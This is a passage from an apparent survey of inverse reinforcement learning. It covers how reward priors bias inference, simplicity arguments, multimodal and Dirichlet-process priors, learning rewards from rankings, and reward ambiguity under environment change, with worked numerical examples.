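Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli prove in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the uniform prior on the hypercube, where every reward lies between −1 and 1, can favour some policies over others. In their two-state counterexample, the agent can stay in the first state or move to the second, which it can never leave but where it still has two actions with different rewards. As the discount factor approaches 1, only the long-run rewards matter, and these are three independent draws, one for staying and one for each action in the second state. A policy that stays is then optimal only if the reward for staying is the highest of the three and the reward for the policy's action in the second state is the next highest, which has probability 1/6. The two policies that leave are each optimal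 with probability 1/3, whereas an equal split among the four deterministic policies would give each 1/4.

In this environment the uniform prior favours leaving, because an agent that leaves can take the better of two long-run rewards. In the three-action example it favours staying. Which action the prior favours therefore depends on how the states connect, and those connections are not evidence of what the agent wants.

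The form of the reward can introduce a stronger bias. Lazzati and Metelli consider an agent that can stay in its current state or switch to the other of two states, with rewards that depend only on the state. Always switching is optimal only if both states have the same reward, so the uniform prior, like any other prior with a density, gives this policy probability zero.

The hypercube prior gives all deterministic policies equal weight on average if the transition function is also drawn uniformly at random, because for every environment that favours one policy there is another with the actions swapped. This does not extend to the two noisy behaviour models, and a learner usually has demonstrations from only one environment anyway.

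### Three ways to choose from the feasible set

The bias matters because the learner has to act on one reward in the feasible set or some combination of them. Lazzati and Metelli sort the existing methods into three groups. Best-case methods plan with any reward in the set, which works if that reward is the true one. Worst-case methods choose the policy that minimises the largest possible loss over the set. Average-case methods minimise the expected loss under a prior.

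In the coin example, with each weight between −3 and 3, the feasible pairs of coin and door weights run from (−1, 3) to (3, −1). In the held-out house, the red room is worth the coin weight and the blue room is worth the door weight. A best-case learner chooses a feasible pair arbitrarily and enters the room that is worth more under that pair, so it may lose as much as 4. A worst-case learner picks a door at random, which caps its expected loss at 2. For an average-case learner with a uniform prior on the weights, the mean pair is (1, 1), so the two doors tie, each with an expected loss of 1.

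The worst-case guarantee depends on the bound of 3. With a bound of 5 the cap would be 4, and with no bound there would be no cap. Lazzati and Metelli, who had earlier proposed a worst-case method, object that the choice of bounded set introduces an unknown bias. The optimisation is also hard in general because it involves maximising a convex function.

The average case is much easier to compute. The expected loss of a policy $\pi'$ is

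$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\pi V^\pi(R)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\pi'}(R)\big],$$

where $V^\pi(R)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in the new environment under reward $R$. The first term does not depend on $\pi'$. Return is linear in the reward, so the second term equals the return of $\pi'$ under the average reward. The learner can therefore average the rewards once and plan with the result, as Ramachandran and Amir had already shown for their posterior mean. Everything then depends on the prior that defines the average.

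### Giving every policy the same share

To remove the bias, Lazzati and Metelli replace the bound on rewards with bounds on two quantities derived from them. One is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the best expected return from state $s$. The other is the advantage, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, which is zero for the best action and negative for the others. Any reward can be rebuilt from these two:

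$$R(s,a) = V^*(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,V^*(s') + A^*(s,a).$$

For any deterministic policy, we can choose any value for each state and any negative advantage for each action the policy does not take, and the formula gives a reward function that makes the policy optimal. If the values and advantages come from the same ranges for every policy, each policy should be optimal for the same volume of reward functions.

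The formula stretches volumes by a factor that depends on the policy. Lazzati and Metelli correct for this by multiplying the bound on the values by $k_\pi = |\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)|^{-1/n}$, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and $n$ is the number of states. In the three-action example, $k_\pi$ is 10 for staying and about 3.16 for leaving, and with this correction each action is optimal with probability exactly 1/3.

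The corrected prior would be a strange description of what anyone wants. If $C$ is the bound on values before the correction, the reward in B can be as large as $C$ when staying is optimal, but only about $0.32\,C$ when leaving is optimal. The only reason for this restriction is to make the volumes equal, and nothing about agents explains why those who leave for B should like it less than some of those who stay away.

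The noisy behaviour models need no such correction, but "equal weight" has a narrower meaning for them. Each policy's feasible set occupies the same volume within the new set of rewards, but the agent's action probabilities are not uniformly distributed. With one state and two actions, a uniform draw from the new set makes the log-odds of the first action uniform, so a probability of 0.9 for that action gets about 2.8 times the density of a probability of 0.5. As in the traveller example, a prior cannot be uniform over both log-odds and probabilities.

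Even for deterministic policies, an equal share depends on how the programmer defines the actions. If the two ways of leaving A are two doors into the same room, the programmer might reasonably record them as one action, "leave". Staying then gets 1/2 of the weight instead of 1/3.

### The average reward and what it does elsewhere

With these priors the average over the feasible set has a closed form, so the learner needs no sampling. After shifting and rescaling, which do not affect the ranking of policies, Lazzati and Metelli obtain the following rewards for states the expert visits:

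| Behaviour model | Average reward for action $a$ in state $s$ |
|---|---|
| Exact optimality | 1 if the expert takes $a$ in $s$, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum causal entropy | $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann | $\log \pi(a \mid s) - \max_{a'} \log \pi(a' \mid s)$ |

The new priors allow positive and negative values symmetrically, so the values average to zero and drop out of the formula for $R$, leaving only the advantages. Under exact optimality, the advantages average to the same negative number for every action the expert did not take. Under the noisy models, the policy determines the advantages exactly, and they equal the logarithms in the table up to scale.

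Estimating these averages also requires only demonstrations, and few of them. If the expert is exactly optimal, the learner only has to see it act once in each state it visits. If there are 100 such states and each appears in at least a tenth of the demonstrations, 76 demonstrations are enough to recover the average reward exactly with 95% confidence, provided each demonstration has at least as many steps as there are states.

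But all three rewards only restate the behaviour, and the logarithm of the policy is the trivial solution of Cao and colleagues' formula. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that earlier work had considered this log-policy reward and found that it can cause errors in new environments. They contribute a justification for using it, which is that it minimises average loss when the learner has no further assumptions.

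Lazzati and Metelli's simulations use 10 by 10 grids with five actions, one for each direction and one for staying put. The new grid reverses the directions, so "left" moves the agent right. In one simulation, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The learner planned in the reversed grid with the average reward, and they compared its policy with a "mimic", the policy that comes closest to reproducing how often the expert took each action in each state. The two policies were quite similar, and both largely repeated the demonstrated actions. The main difference was that the mimic gave more weight to states the expert visited often, whereas the learner treated all visited states alike. The results for noisy experts were much the same.

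When the expert visits every state, the learner provably replays the expert's behaviour under the exactly optimal and Boltzmann models. It takes the expert's preferred action in every state of the new environment, whatever that action now does. For example, in a corridor of five cells with a charger at the right-hand end, the expert presses "right" in the first four cells and stays in the fifth. Suppose the controls are then reversed, so that "right" moves the learner left, and the learner starts in the leftmost cell. Pressing "right" earns it the maximum reward of 1, so it keeps pushing against the left-hand wall and never reaches the charger. A learner with a prior for sparse rewards that depend only on the state could conclude that the charger was the goal and press "left" to reach it. In this case, the prior's bias towards a certain kind of goal makes the demonstrations useful in the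 new environment.

In states the expert never visits, the average reward under exact optimality is $1/k$ for each of the $k$ actions, because each action is best in an equal share of the policies. The learner therefore has no reason to prefer one action there to another, except to return to a visited state where it can resume the replay. When all policies have equal weight, what the expert did in one state provides no evidence about what it would do in another, so the learner has little basis for extrapolation.

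The prior is also neutral only in the environment it was computed for. Lazzati and Metelli construct an environment in which two actions both keep the agent where it is, and a new environment in which one of those actions moves it to a different state. With a discount factor close to 1, a bound of 1 on the values before the correction and a bound of 2 on the advantages, their formulas imply that staying is optimal in the new environment with probability 1/3 and leaving with probability 2/3. As the bound on the advantages grows, these probabilities approach 1/4 and 3/4.

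A prior that changes with the environment and the behaviour model would make no sense as a belief about the expert, whose wishes do not depend on where a researcher records them. Lazzati and Metelli reply that they do not assume the expert's reward comes from this distribution. They use the prior as a "mathematical tool" for choosing a policy that is less optimistic than one chosen for the best case and less conservative than one chosen for the worst. This answers the objection, but it also means that a low average loss under the prior does not predict a low actual loss, so the method has to be judged by its results. The comparison with the mimic is not enough to judge it, because it shows how closely the learner copies the expert, not how much true return the learner loses. Lazzati and Metelli themselves call for broader experiments to find out where the method generalises well.

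### Simplicity cannot separate wants from mistakes

Preferring simple explanations is the other traditional way to choose without special knowledge. In the previous section's examples, the programmer fixed the behaviour model and the learner favoured simpler rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether this preference still works when the learner does not know how rational the agent is.

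They give the learner the environment and the agent's complete policy $\pi$, including what the agent would do in situations that have not come up, so further observation cannot help. The learner must infer the reward $R$ and the "planner" $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the behaviour if $p(R) = \pi$.

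If the planner is unrestricted, every reward is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because some planner returns $\pi$ for every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier theorem on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever policy it adopts, the learner's loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some compatible reward.

One would expect a preference for simplicity to exclude such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and exhibit three degenerate pairs that are all compatible with $\pi$:

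- An indifferent planner returns $\pi$ for every reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward $R_\pi$ is 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes and 0 for any other.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is $-R_\pi$.

Each of the three degenerate pairs is longer than the shortest compatible pair by at most a small constant. A short instruction that applies the shortest pair's planner to its reward produces $\pi$, so the shortest program for $\pi$ is at most slightly longer than that pair. Adding a few lines to this program gives any of the three degenerate pairs.

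This holds even for a perfectly rational agent that wants only coins. The shortest program for its policy may well be "find the route to the most coins", but the indifferent planner can contain that whole program while the reward function paired with it is zero. A simplicity prior favours a short description of the behaviour but does not determine which part of that description counts as the goal.

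A similar argument shows that simplicity barely distinguishes a reward from its opposite. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward before applying $p$. The pair $(-p, -R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, and the two minus signs add little to the length of its description. So an agent that collects coins because it likes them is about as simple to describe as one that hates coins and consistently acts to minimise its own reward.

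Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A faithful account of human planning would have to include, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and one person's answers may change with the order of the questions. Dividing behaviour into reward and bias therefore requires many choices that the behaviour itself does not determine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, which they support with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

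The proof also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as negating a reward are short, and there is no generally accepted definition of such a language. Even the "small" constant can have a large effect, because under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a difference of ten bits changes the probability by a factor of about a thousand. A reward could therefore be far more probable than its opposite because of the choice of language rather than anything about the agent.

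Changing the measure of simplicity does not easily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent planner is still simple if the measure includes running time. Limiting only the reward's complexity fails because the indifferent planner's reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is trivial. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a planner that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest could still meet this requirement.

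The greedy planner's reward, $R_\pi$, equals Lazzati and Metelli's average reward for an optimal expert on the states the expert visits. Two different attempts at neutrality thus lead to a reward that only records what the agent did.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or rationality that it cannot get from observation alone. People must share many of these, since they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. One possible source of such assumptions is the agent's internal workings. In their example, Alice calls a bet at poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the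 better hand. These two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Examining how she decides could distinguish them, because she estimates her chances from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second. But this requires a further assumption about which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept that behaviour alone is not enough to infer rewards and propose adding tasks whose rewards are already known. If a person is known to want the coin in one house and walks towards it, then in that house we can reject the theory that she does the opposite of what she wants. A learner can use many such cases to fit a planner or, as Schwarzer and colleagues prefer, to learn directly which rewards go with which behaviour. This works if behaviour in the new task comes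 from the same distribution as in the training tasks. When her reward in the new task is unknown, we cannot confirm this from her behaviour, because a change in what she wants could look the same as a change in how she plans. Also, if an observer inferred the known rewards from what people did, he had already decided which of their actions were mistakes.

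## Priors with several peaks

A programmer who cannot say exactly what an agent wants may still be confident that it has one of a few distinct goals. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) give the example of a railway station, where some people have come to travel and others to pick up a passenger. A multimodal prior expresses this knowledge with several separate peaks, one for each kind of goal, and little weight on the reward functions between them.

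### Three things called multimodal

Researchers also call posteriors and demonstrations multimodal, and neither use implies a prior with several peaks.

A posterior can have several peaks even under a flat prior, if very different reward functions predict the demonstrations well and the ones in between predict them badly. Ambiguity alone does not create several peaks. In the coin-and-door example, the rewards that fit form an unbroken line, and a Gaussian prior has a single peak along it. There is also only one peak under a Gaussian prior whenever the agent is exactly optimal and the learner knows its whole policy, because linear inequalities then define the feasible set, and a Gaussian has only one highest point on such a set. Separate peaks can appear when the reward depends non-linearly on its parameters, or when the learner sees only part of the policy.

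Demonstrations are multimodal when they come from several agents with different goals, or from one agent whose goals vary from day to day. Suppose half the agents want coins, half want blue doors, and each chooses between a room with a coin behind a red door and an empty room behind a blue door. Half the choices will go each way, just as they would for a single agent that weights the two features equally. A learner that assumes all the agents share one reward will infer those equal weights, which describe none of the agents, and more demonstrations will make it more certain of them.

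### How a mixture prior changes with evidence

A prior with several peaks is easiest to handle as a mixture of simpler priors $P_k$, each with a weight $\rho_k$, where the weights sum to one:

$$P(R) = \sum_k \rho_k\, P_k(R).$$

To update it, multiply by the likelihood. Bayes' formula for one component on its own gives $P(D \mid R)\,P_k(R) = m_k\, P_k(R \mid D)$, where

$$m_k = \int P(D \mid R)\, P_k(R)\, dR$$

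is the average probability that the component gave to the demonstrations. Adding up the components and normalising gives

$$P(R \mid D) = \sum_k \rho'_k\, P_k(R \mid D), \qquad \rho'_k = \frac{\rho_k\, m_k}{\sum_j \rho_j\, m_j}.$$

Each component is therefore updated as if it were the whole prior, and its weight grows or shrinks according to how well it predicted the data. Because $m_k$ is an average, a broad component that contains the best-fitting reward can still lose weight if it also contains many rewards that fit badly.

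In the coin-and-door example, the Beta-type prior has peaks at 0 and 2 for each weight. Along the line of rewards that fit the demonstrations, its density is proportional to $1/(w_1(2-w_1))$, which is 5.3 times as high at (1.9, 0.1) as at (1, 1) and grows without limit towards the ends. As demonstrations accumulate, the posterior concentrates around (2, 0) and (0, 2), with half the probability near each. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior peaked at (1, 1).

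We can treat the two peaks as single points to simplify the arithmetic. More demonstrations from the training house leave their weights at one half, because both points predict the same behaviour there. Suppose the learner then sees the agent choose the coin behind a red door over the empty room behind a blue door. That choice has probability 0.88 under the peak at (2, 0) and 0.12 under the peak at (0, 2), so these become the new weights. After a second such choice, the weight on (2, 0) rises to 0.98.

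After one choice, the posterior mean of the reward weights under the two-peaked prior is (1.76, 0.24). Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1 for each weight, the same choice moves the mean only to about (1.36, 0.64), because much of that prior's probability lies near (1, 1), where either choice is about equally likely. The learner needs less evidence to identify the agent's goal under a prior with peaks, as long as the goal is at one of them.

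### One action for two peaks

The learner often has to act before it has seen such a choice. Suppose the held-out house has the two rooms above and a third with 0.6 of each feature, such as a smaller coin behind a partly blue door.

| Room | Value if the reward is (2, 0) | Value if the reward is (0, 2) | Value under the mean, (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, red door | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty, blue door | 0 | 2 | 1 |
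| 0.6 of each feature | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A learner that plans with the posterior mean reward goes to the third room, even though that room is the best choice under neither peak. It does so because each of the other rooms earns 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of only 1. If the learner knew the goal, it could earn 2.

Planning with the average reward still maximises expected return because return is linear in the reward, so the peaks make no difference to a single decision. Under a Gaussian posterior with mean (1, 1), the learner would go to the same room.

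The peaks do matter to a designer who wants to avoid bad outcomes. If the third room has only 0.45 of each feature, it is worth 0.9 for certain, while the other rooms are each worth 1 on average. A designer who maximises the mean reward would choose one of the other rooms. A cautious designer might well accept 0.9 to avoid an even chance of earning nothing, a risk that the mean reward does not reflect.

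If the learner can ask whether the agent wants the coin or the blue door, it can earn 2 whatever the answer, so asking is worth up to 0.8 in the house with the 0.6 room. A learner that replaces its posterior with the mean, (1, 1), before planning has no reason to ask, because it treats the reward as known. The argument for planning with the mean applies only to policies that do not respond to new evidence about the reward, so it does not cover a learner that can gather such evidence while acting.

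A learner also goes wrong if it averages the parameters of a non-linear reward instead of the reward itself. Suppose an agent in a corridor of nine cells is equally likely to want to reach cell 1 or cell 9, and the parameter is the position of the goal. The average position is cell 5, where the agent earns nothing under either hypothesis. The average reward function is 0.5 at each end and 0 in the middle, so a learner that uses it goes to one end.

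The average also depends on the scale of each reward. In the Boltzmann model with a fixed $\beta$, an agent that rarely makes mistakes appears to have larger rewards. If agents that prefer blue doors are more careful than those that prefer coins, the learner might infer (0, 6) for the door group and (2, 0) for the coin group. The average is then (1, 3), so the learner goes to the blue door even though the two goals are equally probable.

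A MAP estimate avoids compromises by keeping one peak and discarding the rest. In the house with three rooms, this earns either 2 or nothing, and a slight difference in the prior decides which peak it keeps. If the coin peak has probability $p$, the red door earns $2p$ on average, so keeping only one peak gives the best action only when $p$ is at least 0.6 (red door) or at most 0.4 (blue door). The highest peak also may not be the most probable. A narrow peak with 20% of the probability and a standard deviation of 0.1 is 1.25 times as high as a broad one with 80% of the probability and a standard deviation of 0.5.

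### Peaks that nobody put in the prior

*Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) looks for separate peaks in the likelihood itself. Evaluating a reward function takes a lot of computation because the program has to compute the optimal policy for it, so the method fits a Gaussian process to the scores computed so far and uses it to choose which reward function to try next. This Gaussian process is a prior over how well each reward function fits the demonstrations, whereas Levine and colleagues use one as a prior over the rewards themselves.

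Standard kernels failed at this, because they treat two reward functions with distant parameters as unrelated even if the two differ only by a constant. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare reward functions through

$$g_\tau(R) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{e^{R(\tau)} + \sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the discounted return of an expert's demonstration and the sum runs over random trajectories with the same starting state and length. Potential shaping adds the same amount to every one of these returns, apart from a term for the final state that vanishes as the trajectories grow longer. The added amount cancels, so equivalent rewards get the same value of $g_\tau$ and the search does not waste evaluations on them.

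The search found several regions of good fit in a gridworld with coins and in a model of a Swedish town's road network. In the road network, one family of good solutions formed bands, where any reward fit well if it traded travel time against turns at the right rate. Ramachandran and Amir's method, with a uniform prior, gave high probability only to rewards near the true one. Under a uniform prior the posterior is proportional to the likelihood, so an exact calculation would have given the other regions the same density. The sampler probably missed them because it moves through reward space in small random steps and can stay on one peak for a long time. The demonstrations did not favour the region near the true reward over the others, so finding only that region makes the method look more successful than it was.

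In the gridworld, Bayesian optimisation also needed fewer evaluations to match the expert's return, 16 on average compared with about 630 for the sampler. However, it matched the expert in 70% of runs, while the sampler did so in 80%.

Some of the rewards that Balakrishnan and colleagues' search found fitted the demonstrations better than the true reward did. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to bring its gripper to a target, and the reward penalised the gripper for being further away than some threshold. Early in the search, the best-fitting reward had a small threshold, so the gripper had to approach the target. A later reward fitted better, but its threshold was so large that the gripper could stop well short, and the success rate fell. In a maze, the search came close to the true target by the fourth iteration, then moved on to better-fitting targets further away without a matching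 increase in return. Better fit is therefore a poor reason to prefer one peak to another, and a prior favouring small thresholds would have helped the robot arm. The search covered only two or three parameters at a time, within fixed bounds, so the results are little guide to how many peaks to expect in larger reward spaces.

### Fitting the peaks to a crowd of agents

A learner can estimate the peaks from demonstrations, so a programmer doesn't have to set them by hand. If the demonstrations come from agents with different goals, the learner can cluster the demonstrations, fit a reward function to each cluster, and use the fitted rewards as the peaks of its prior for the next agent.

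Babeş-Vroman and colleagues do this by expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit mixtures. The programmer supplies unlabelled demonstrations and the number of clusters, $K$. Starting from random rewards, the algorithm computes the probability that demonstration $i$ belongs to cluster $j$,

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\rho_j \prod_{(s,a)} \pi_j(a \mid s)}{\sum_l \rho_l \prod_{(s,a)} \pi_l(a \mid s)},$$

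where the products run over the states and actions in the demonstration and $\pi_j$ is the noisy policy for the cluster's current reward. This is the mixture update with each component reduced to a single point. The algorithm then sets each $\rho_j$ to the average of $z_{ij}$ over all the demonstrations, refits each reward by maximum likelihood with demonstration $i$ counted in proportion to $z_{ij}$, and repeats. It returns $K$ rewards and their shares of the population. For a new demonstration, the learner reweights the $K$ rewards by Bayes' formula and plans with their average.

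Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tried this in a 5 × 5 grid where one expert walked around puddles and the other ignored them. With $K$ set to 5, the algorithm found two distinct policies and three copies, so setting $K$ too high did little harm. In a driving simulator, a person then imitated four kinds of driver, including one who avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road and one who hit every car. When the first of these drivers supplied a new demonstration, clustering led to a better policy, by that driver's own reward, than either pooling all the demonstrations under one reward or using the new demonstration alone. They show the gain only as plotted curves, and the test driver was one of the four kinds in the training set.

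Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, let the data determine how many clusters there are. They use a Dirichlet process, a prior over distributions that allows any number of peaks. Once the learner has sorted $M$ demonstrations into clusters with rewards $R_k$ and sizes $n_k$, the prior for the next agent is

$$P(R) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + M}\, P_0(R) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{\alpha + M}\, \delta(R - R_k).$$

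Here $P_0$ is an ordinary prior, such as a Gaussian, and $\delta(R - R_k)$ is a peak of zero width at $R_k$. The next agent either shares a known goal, with probability proportional to the number of demonstrations that already show it, or has a new goal drawn from $P_0$.

The programmer no longer chooses $K$ but still chooses $\alpha$, which affects how many peaks to expect before seeing the data. With 20 demonstrations and $\alpha = 1$, the expected number of clusters under the prior is 3.6, and the next demonstration has about a 5% chance of having a new goal. With $\alpha = 5$, these figures rise to 8.5 clusters and 20%.

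The program samples from the posterior by moving demonstrations between clusters. For each demonstration, it proposes either an existing cluster, with probability proportional to the cluster's size, or a new cluster with a reward drawn from $P_0$, with probability proportional to $\alpha$. It always accepts the move if the proposed reward gives the demonstration a higher likelihood than the current one does, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio of the proposed likelihood to the current one. It then shifts each cluster's reward slightly in the direction that raises the posterior, with added random noise. The output is a set of sampled clusterings and their rewards, from which Choi and Kim compute the posterior mean reward for a new demonstration.

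To avoid further sampling at that point, they replace $P_0$ with a single reward, the MAP estimate from the new demonstration alone. This will usually give a new goal too much weight, because a component's weight should depend on its average likelihood, and the likelihood at the MAP estimate is close to the component's maximum.

Their highway simulation had three kinds of driver and three demonstrations of each. For new demonstrations from one of these drivers, the expected value difference was 0.30 with a Gaussian $P_0$ and 0.32 with a uniform one, compared with 0.41 for Bayesian inference from each demonstration on its own. Expectation-maximisation did much worse, with an expected value difference of 0.82 when $K$ was 6 and 4.14 when $K$ was 3, the true number of driver types. With $K = 3$ it ended with only 2.2 clusters on average, so it often merged two kinds of driver. This put the prior's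 peaks in the wrong places, and the results were far worse than with no shared prior.

The learner that started afresh also had less data, so the improvement from 0.41 to 0.30 does not measure the effect of having several peaks. A fairer comparison would be with a learner that shares one broad prior across the same demonstrations. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, which assumes a common prior but does not group similar demonstrations. Choi and Kim discuss that method but did not include it in their experiments.

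They also recorded four players of the game *Mario Bros*, three times each. The Dirichlet process produced five clusters and misplaced one demonstration, in which a player collected coins but avoided killing enemies, by grouping it with an expert who collected coins and killed enemies. Expectation-maximisation failed to separate the players even after 100 restarts.

Both methods assume that the reward stays the same throughout a demonstration. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) instead divides an ordinary set of demonstrations into smaller groups of states and actions and explains each group by a simple reward, interpreted as a subgoal. The same kind of rule as in the Dirichlet process determines the number of subgoals. Here the peaks are subgoals that the agent pursues in turn, rather than rival hypotheses about the agent. The method performed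 about as well as single-reward methods on ordinary tasks and better on cyclic tasks, in which the agent ends where it began. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen, Low and Jaillet, 2015) also lets the reward change within a demonstration. It reports better results than expectation-maximisation, a reduced version of its own algorithm.

Later work replaced linear rewards with neural networks. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) does this while still inferring the number of reward functions from unlabelled demonstrations. In *Model-free inverse reinforcement learning with multi-intention, unlabeled, and overlapping demonstrations*, Bighashdel, Jancura and Dubbelman (2022) point out that one demonstration may fit several goals, and argue that existing methods cannot learn the rewards in this case. For example, demonstrators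 who love coins and those who love blue doors both enter the training house's only room, so assigning that demonstration to either group would be arbitrary.

### Peaks from rankings

Demonstrations are often hard to give, such as when a person must steer a robot arm with many joints. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) ask people to rank recorded trajectories instead. The learner does not know who gave which ranking, and the programmer fixes the number of reward functions in advance. Each reward function has a Gaussian prior on its weights, and the prior on their shares of the mixture is uniform. The output is a posterior over the weights and the shares.

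In the model used by Myers and colleagues, a person with reward $R$ ranks a set of trajectories by picking a favourite with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, then repeating the choice among those that remain. Comparisons between two trajectories are not enough to separate the goals in general. Suppose half the people almost always rank three trajectories A, B, C and the other half almost always rank them C, B, A. Each trajectory then wins half its pairwise comparisons, as it would if nobody had any preference. The full rankings differ from those of people with no preference, because they nearly always follow two of the six possible orders. Myers and colleagues prove that unlimited rankings of $K$ trajectories can identify up to $\lfloor (K-2)/2 \rfloor!$ reward functions, or two for the rankings of six that they use.

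The first simulations used pairs of experts with random weights. The error of the two-peaked model fell as it received more rankings, but the error of the single-reward model did not. The single-reward result was inevitable, because the error measured the distance to both experts' weights, and one estimate cannot be close to two different targets.

In a study with 24 people, the instruction for each ranking was either to land a simulated spacecraft softly or to keep it in the air as long as possible. The learner did not see the instructions. On rankings withheld from training, the two-peaked model had an average log-likelihood of −5.91, compared with −8.23 for a single reward. With natural logarithms, guessing uniformly among the 720 possible orders would score −6.58, so the single reward did worse than guessing and the two-peaked model did only somewhat better. The single-reward method also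 used only each person's top choice and fixed the overall size of the weights, so the gap is not due to the second peak alone. In a similar study, pairs of people with different preferences ranked videos of a robot putting a banana on a shelf. The two-peaked model scored −4.70 and the single reward −5.21, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11).

A simulation with five true reward functions gives a cleaner comparison, because only the assumed number of peaks varied. Assuming one peak was significantly worse than assuming five, but assuming three or seven was not. As with the puddles, the exact number mattered less than allowing more than one. The guarantee in Myers and colleagues' theorem does not cover five reward functions with rankings of six items, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but apparently not necessary. They warn that each separate reward may still be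 ambiguous, and allowing several peaks does not remove that ambiguity.

### A comparison from 2026

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) compares a Dirichlet-process prior with a single maximum-entropy reward. In a 10 × 10 grid of coloured objects, ten demonstrations came from an agent that liked red and avoided blue, and ten came from an agent with the opposite preferences. With the Dirichlet-process prior, 500 rounds of sampling produced two clusters, with every demonstration assigned correctly. In another test with the same settings, there were still three clusters after 300 rounds, so the number of peaks depended on how long the program ran.

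Although the Dirichlet process sorted the agents correctly, the rewards it recovered were no closer to the true ones than the single reward was. Katupilla and Lakshminath scaled all weight vectors to length 1 and measured their distance from the true ones. The distance was 1.355 for the Dirichlet process and 1.194 for the single reward, though they caution that the two figures measure slightly different things. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, so both methods recovered weights that pointed in directions almost unrelated to the true ones.

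With a third kind of agent, which liked black and avoided green, the program assigned many demonstrations to the wrong cluster. The grid happened to contain no blue objects, so agents that liked blue could only show that they avoided red, and their paths overlapped with the paths of agents that liked black. A second grid with all the necessary colours did not help, because the paths still overlapped too much. Changing $\alpha$ made no difference either.

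Katupilla and Lakshminath did not test the inferred rewards in a new grid. The highway experiments and the studies with rankings used new demonstrations or rankings, but these came from the same environments and the same kinds of people as in training. Their gains are therefore evidence that priors with several peaks help a learner recognise a familiar goal, but do not show whether they help it pursue that goal in a different environment.

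## What carries over to a new environment

When the agent's reward stays the same but its environment changes, all the learner's evidence about the reward comes from the old environment.

### What more demonstrations can and cannot settle

More demonstrations improve the learner's estimate of the agent's policy, but they cannot remove the ambiguity that remains once the policy is fully known. Skalse and Abate characterise this ambiguity for rewards that depend on the state, the action and the next state. Under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models, two such rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, by "S′-redistribution", or by both. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average:

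$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R'(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s').$$

For example, suppose a courier takes a shortcut that leads past a bakery half the time and past a park the other half. Her reward might be 1 for passing either, or 2 for the bakery and 0 for the park. The shortcut's average reward is 1 in both cases, so she takes it equally often, and even ten thousand recorded trips would not show which reward function is correct. If roadworks later send every trip past the park, the shortcut is worth 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. The relative probability the learner assigns to the two is still the one set by its prior.

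### Two buttons and two rooms

Potential shaping can also lead to worse behaviour in a new environment. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with two buttons. Button 1 takes it to room A and button 2 takes it to room B. Both rooms lead only to the exit, where nothing further happens. The agent gets a reward of 2 in room A, 1 in room B and 0 for pressing a button. With a discount factor of 0.9, button 1 is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and button 2 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

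We can shape this reward with a potential of 2 in room A and 0 everywhere else. The reward for pressing button 1 rises by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the reward in room A falls by 2. The shaped reward is therefore 1.8 for pressing button 1, 0 in room A and 1 in room B. Button 1 is still worth 1.8 and button 2 0.9, so the agent would behave the same way.

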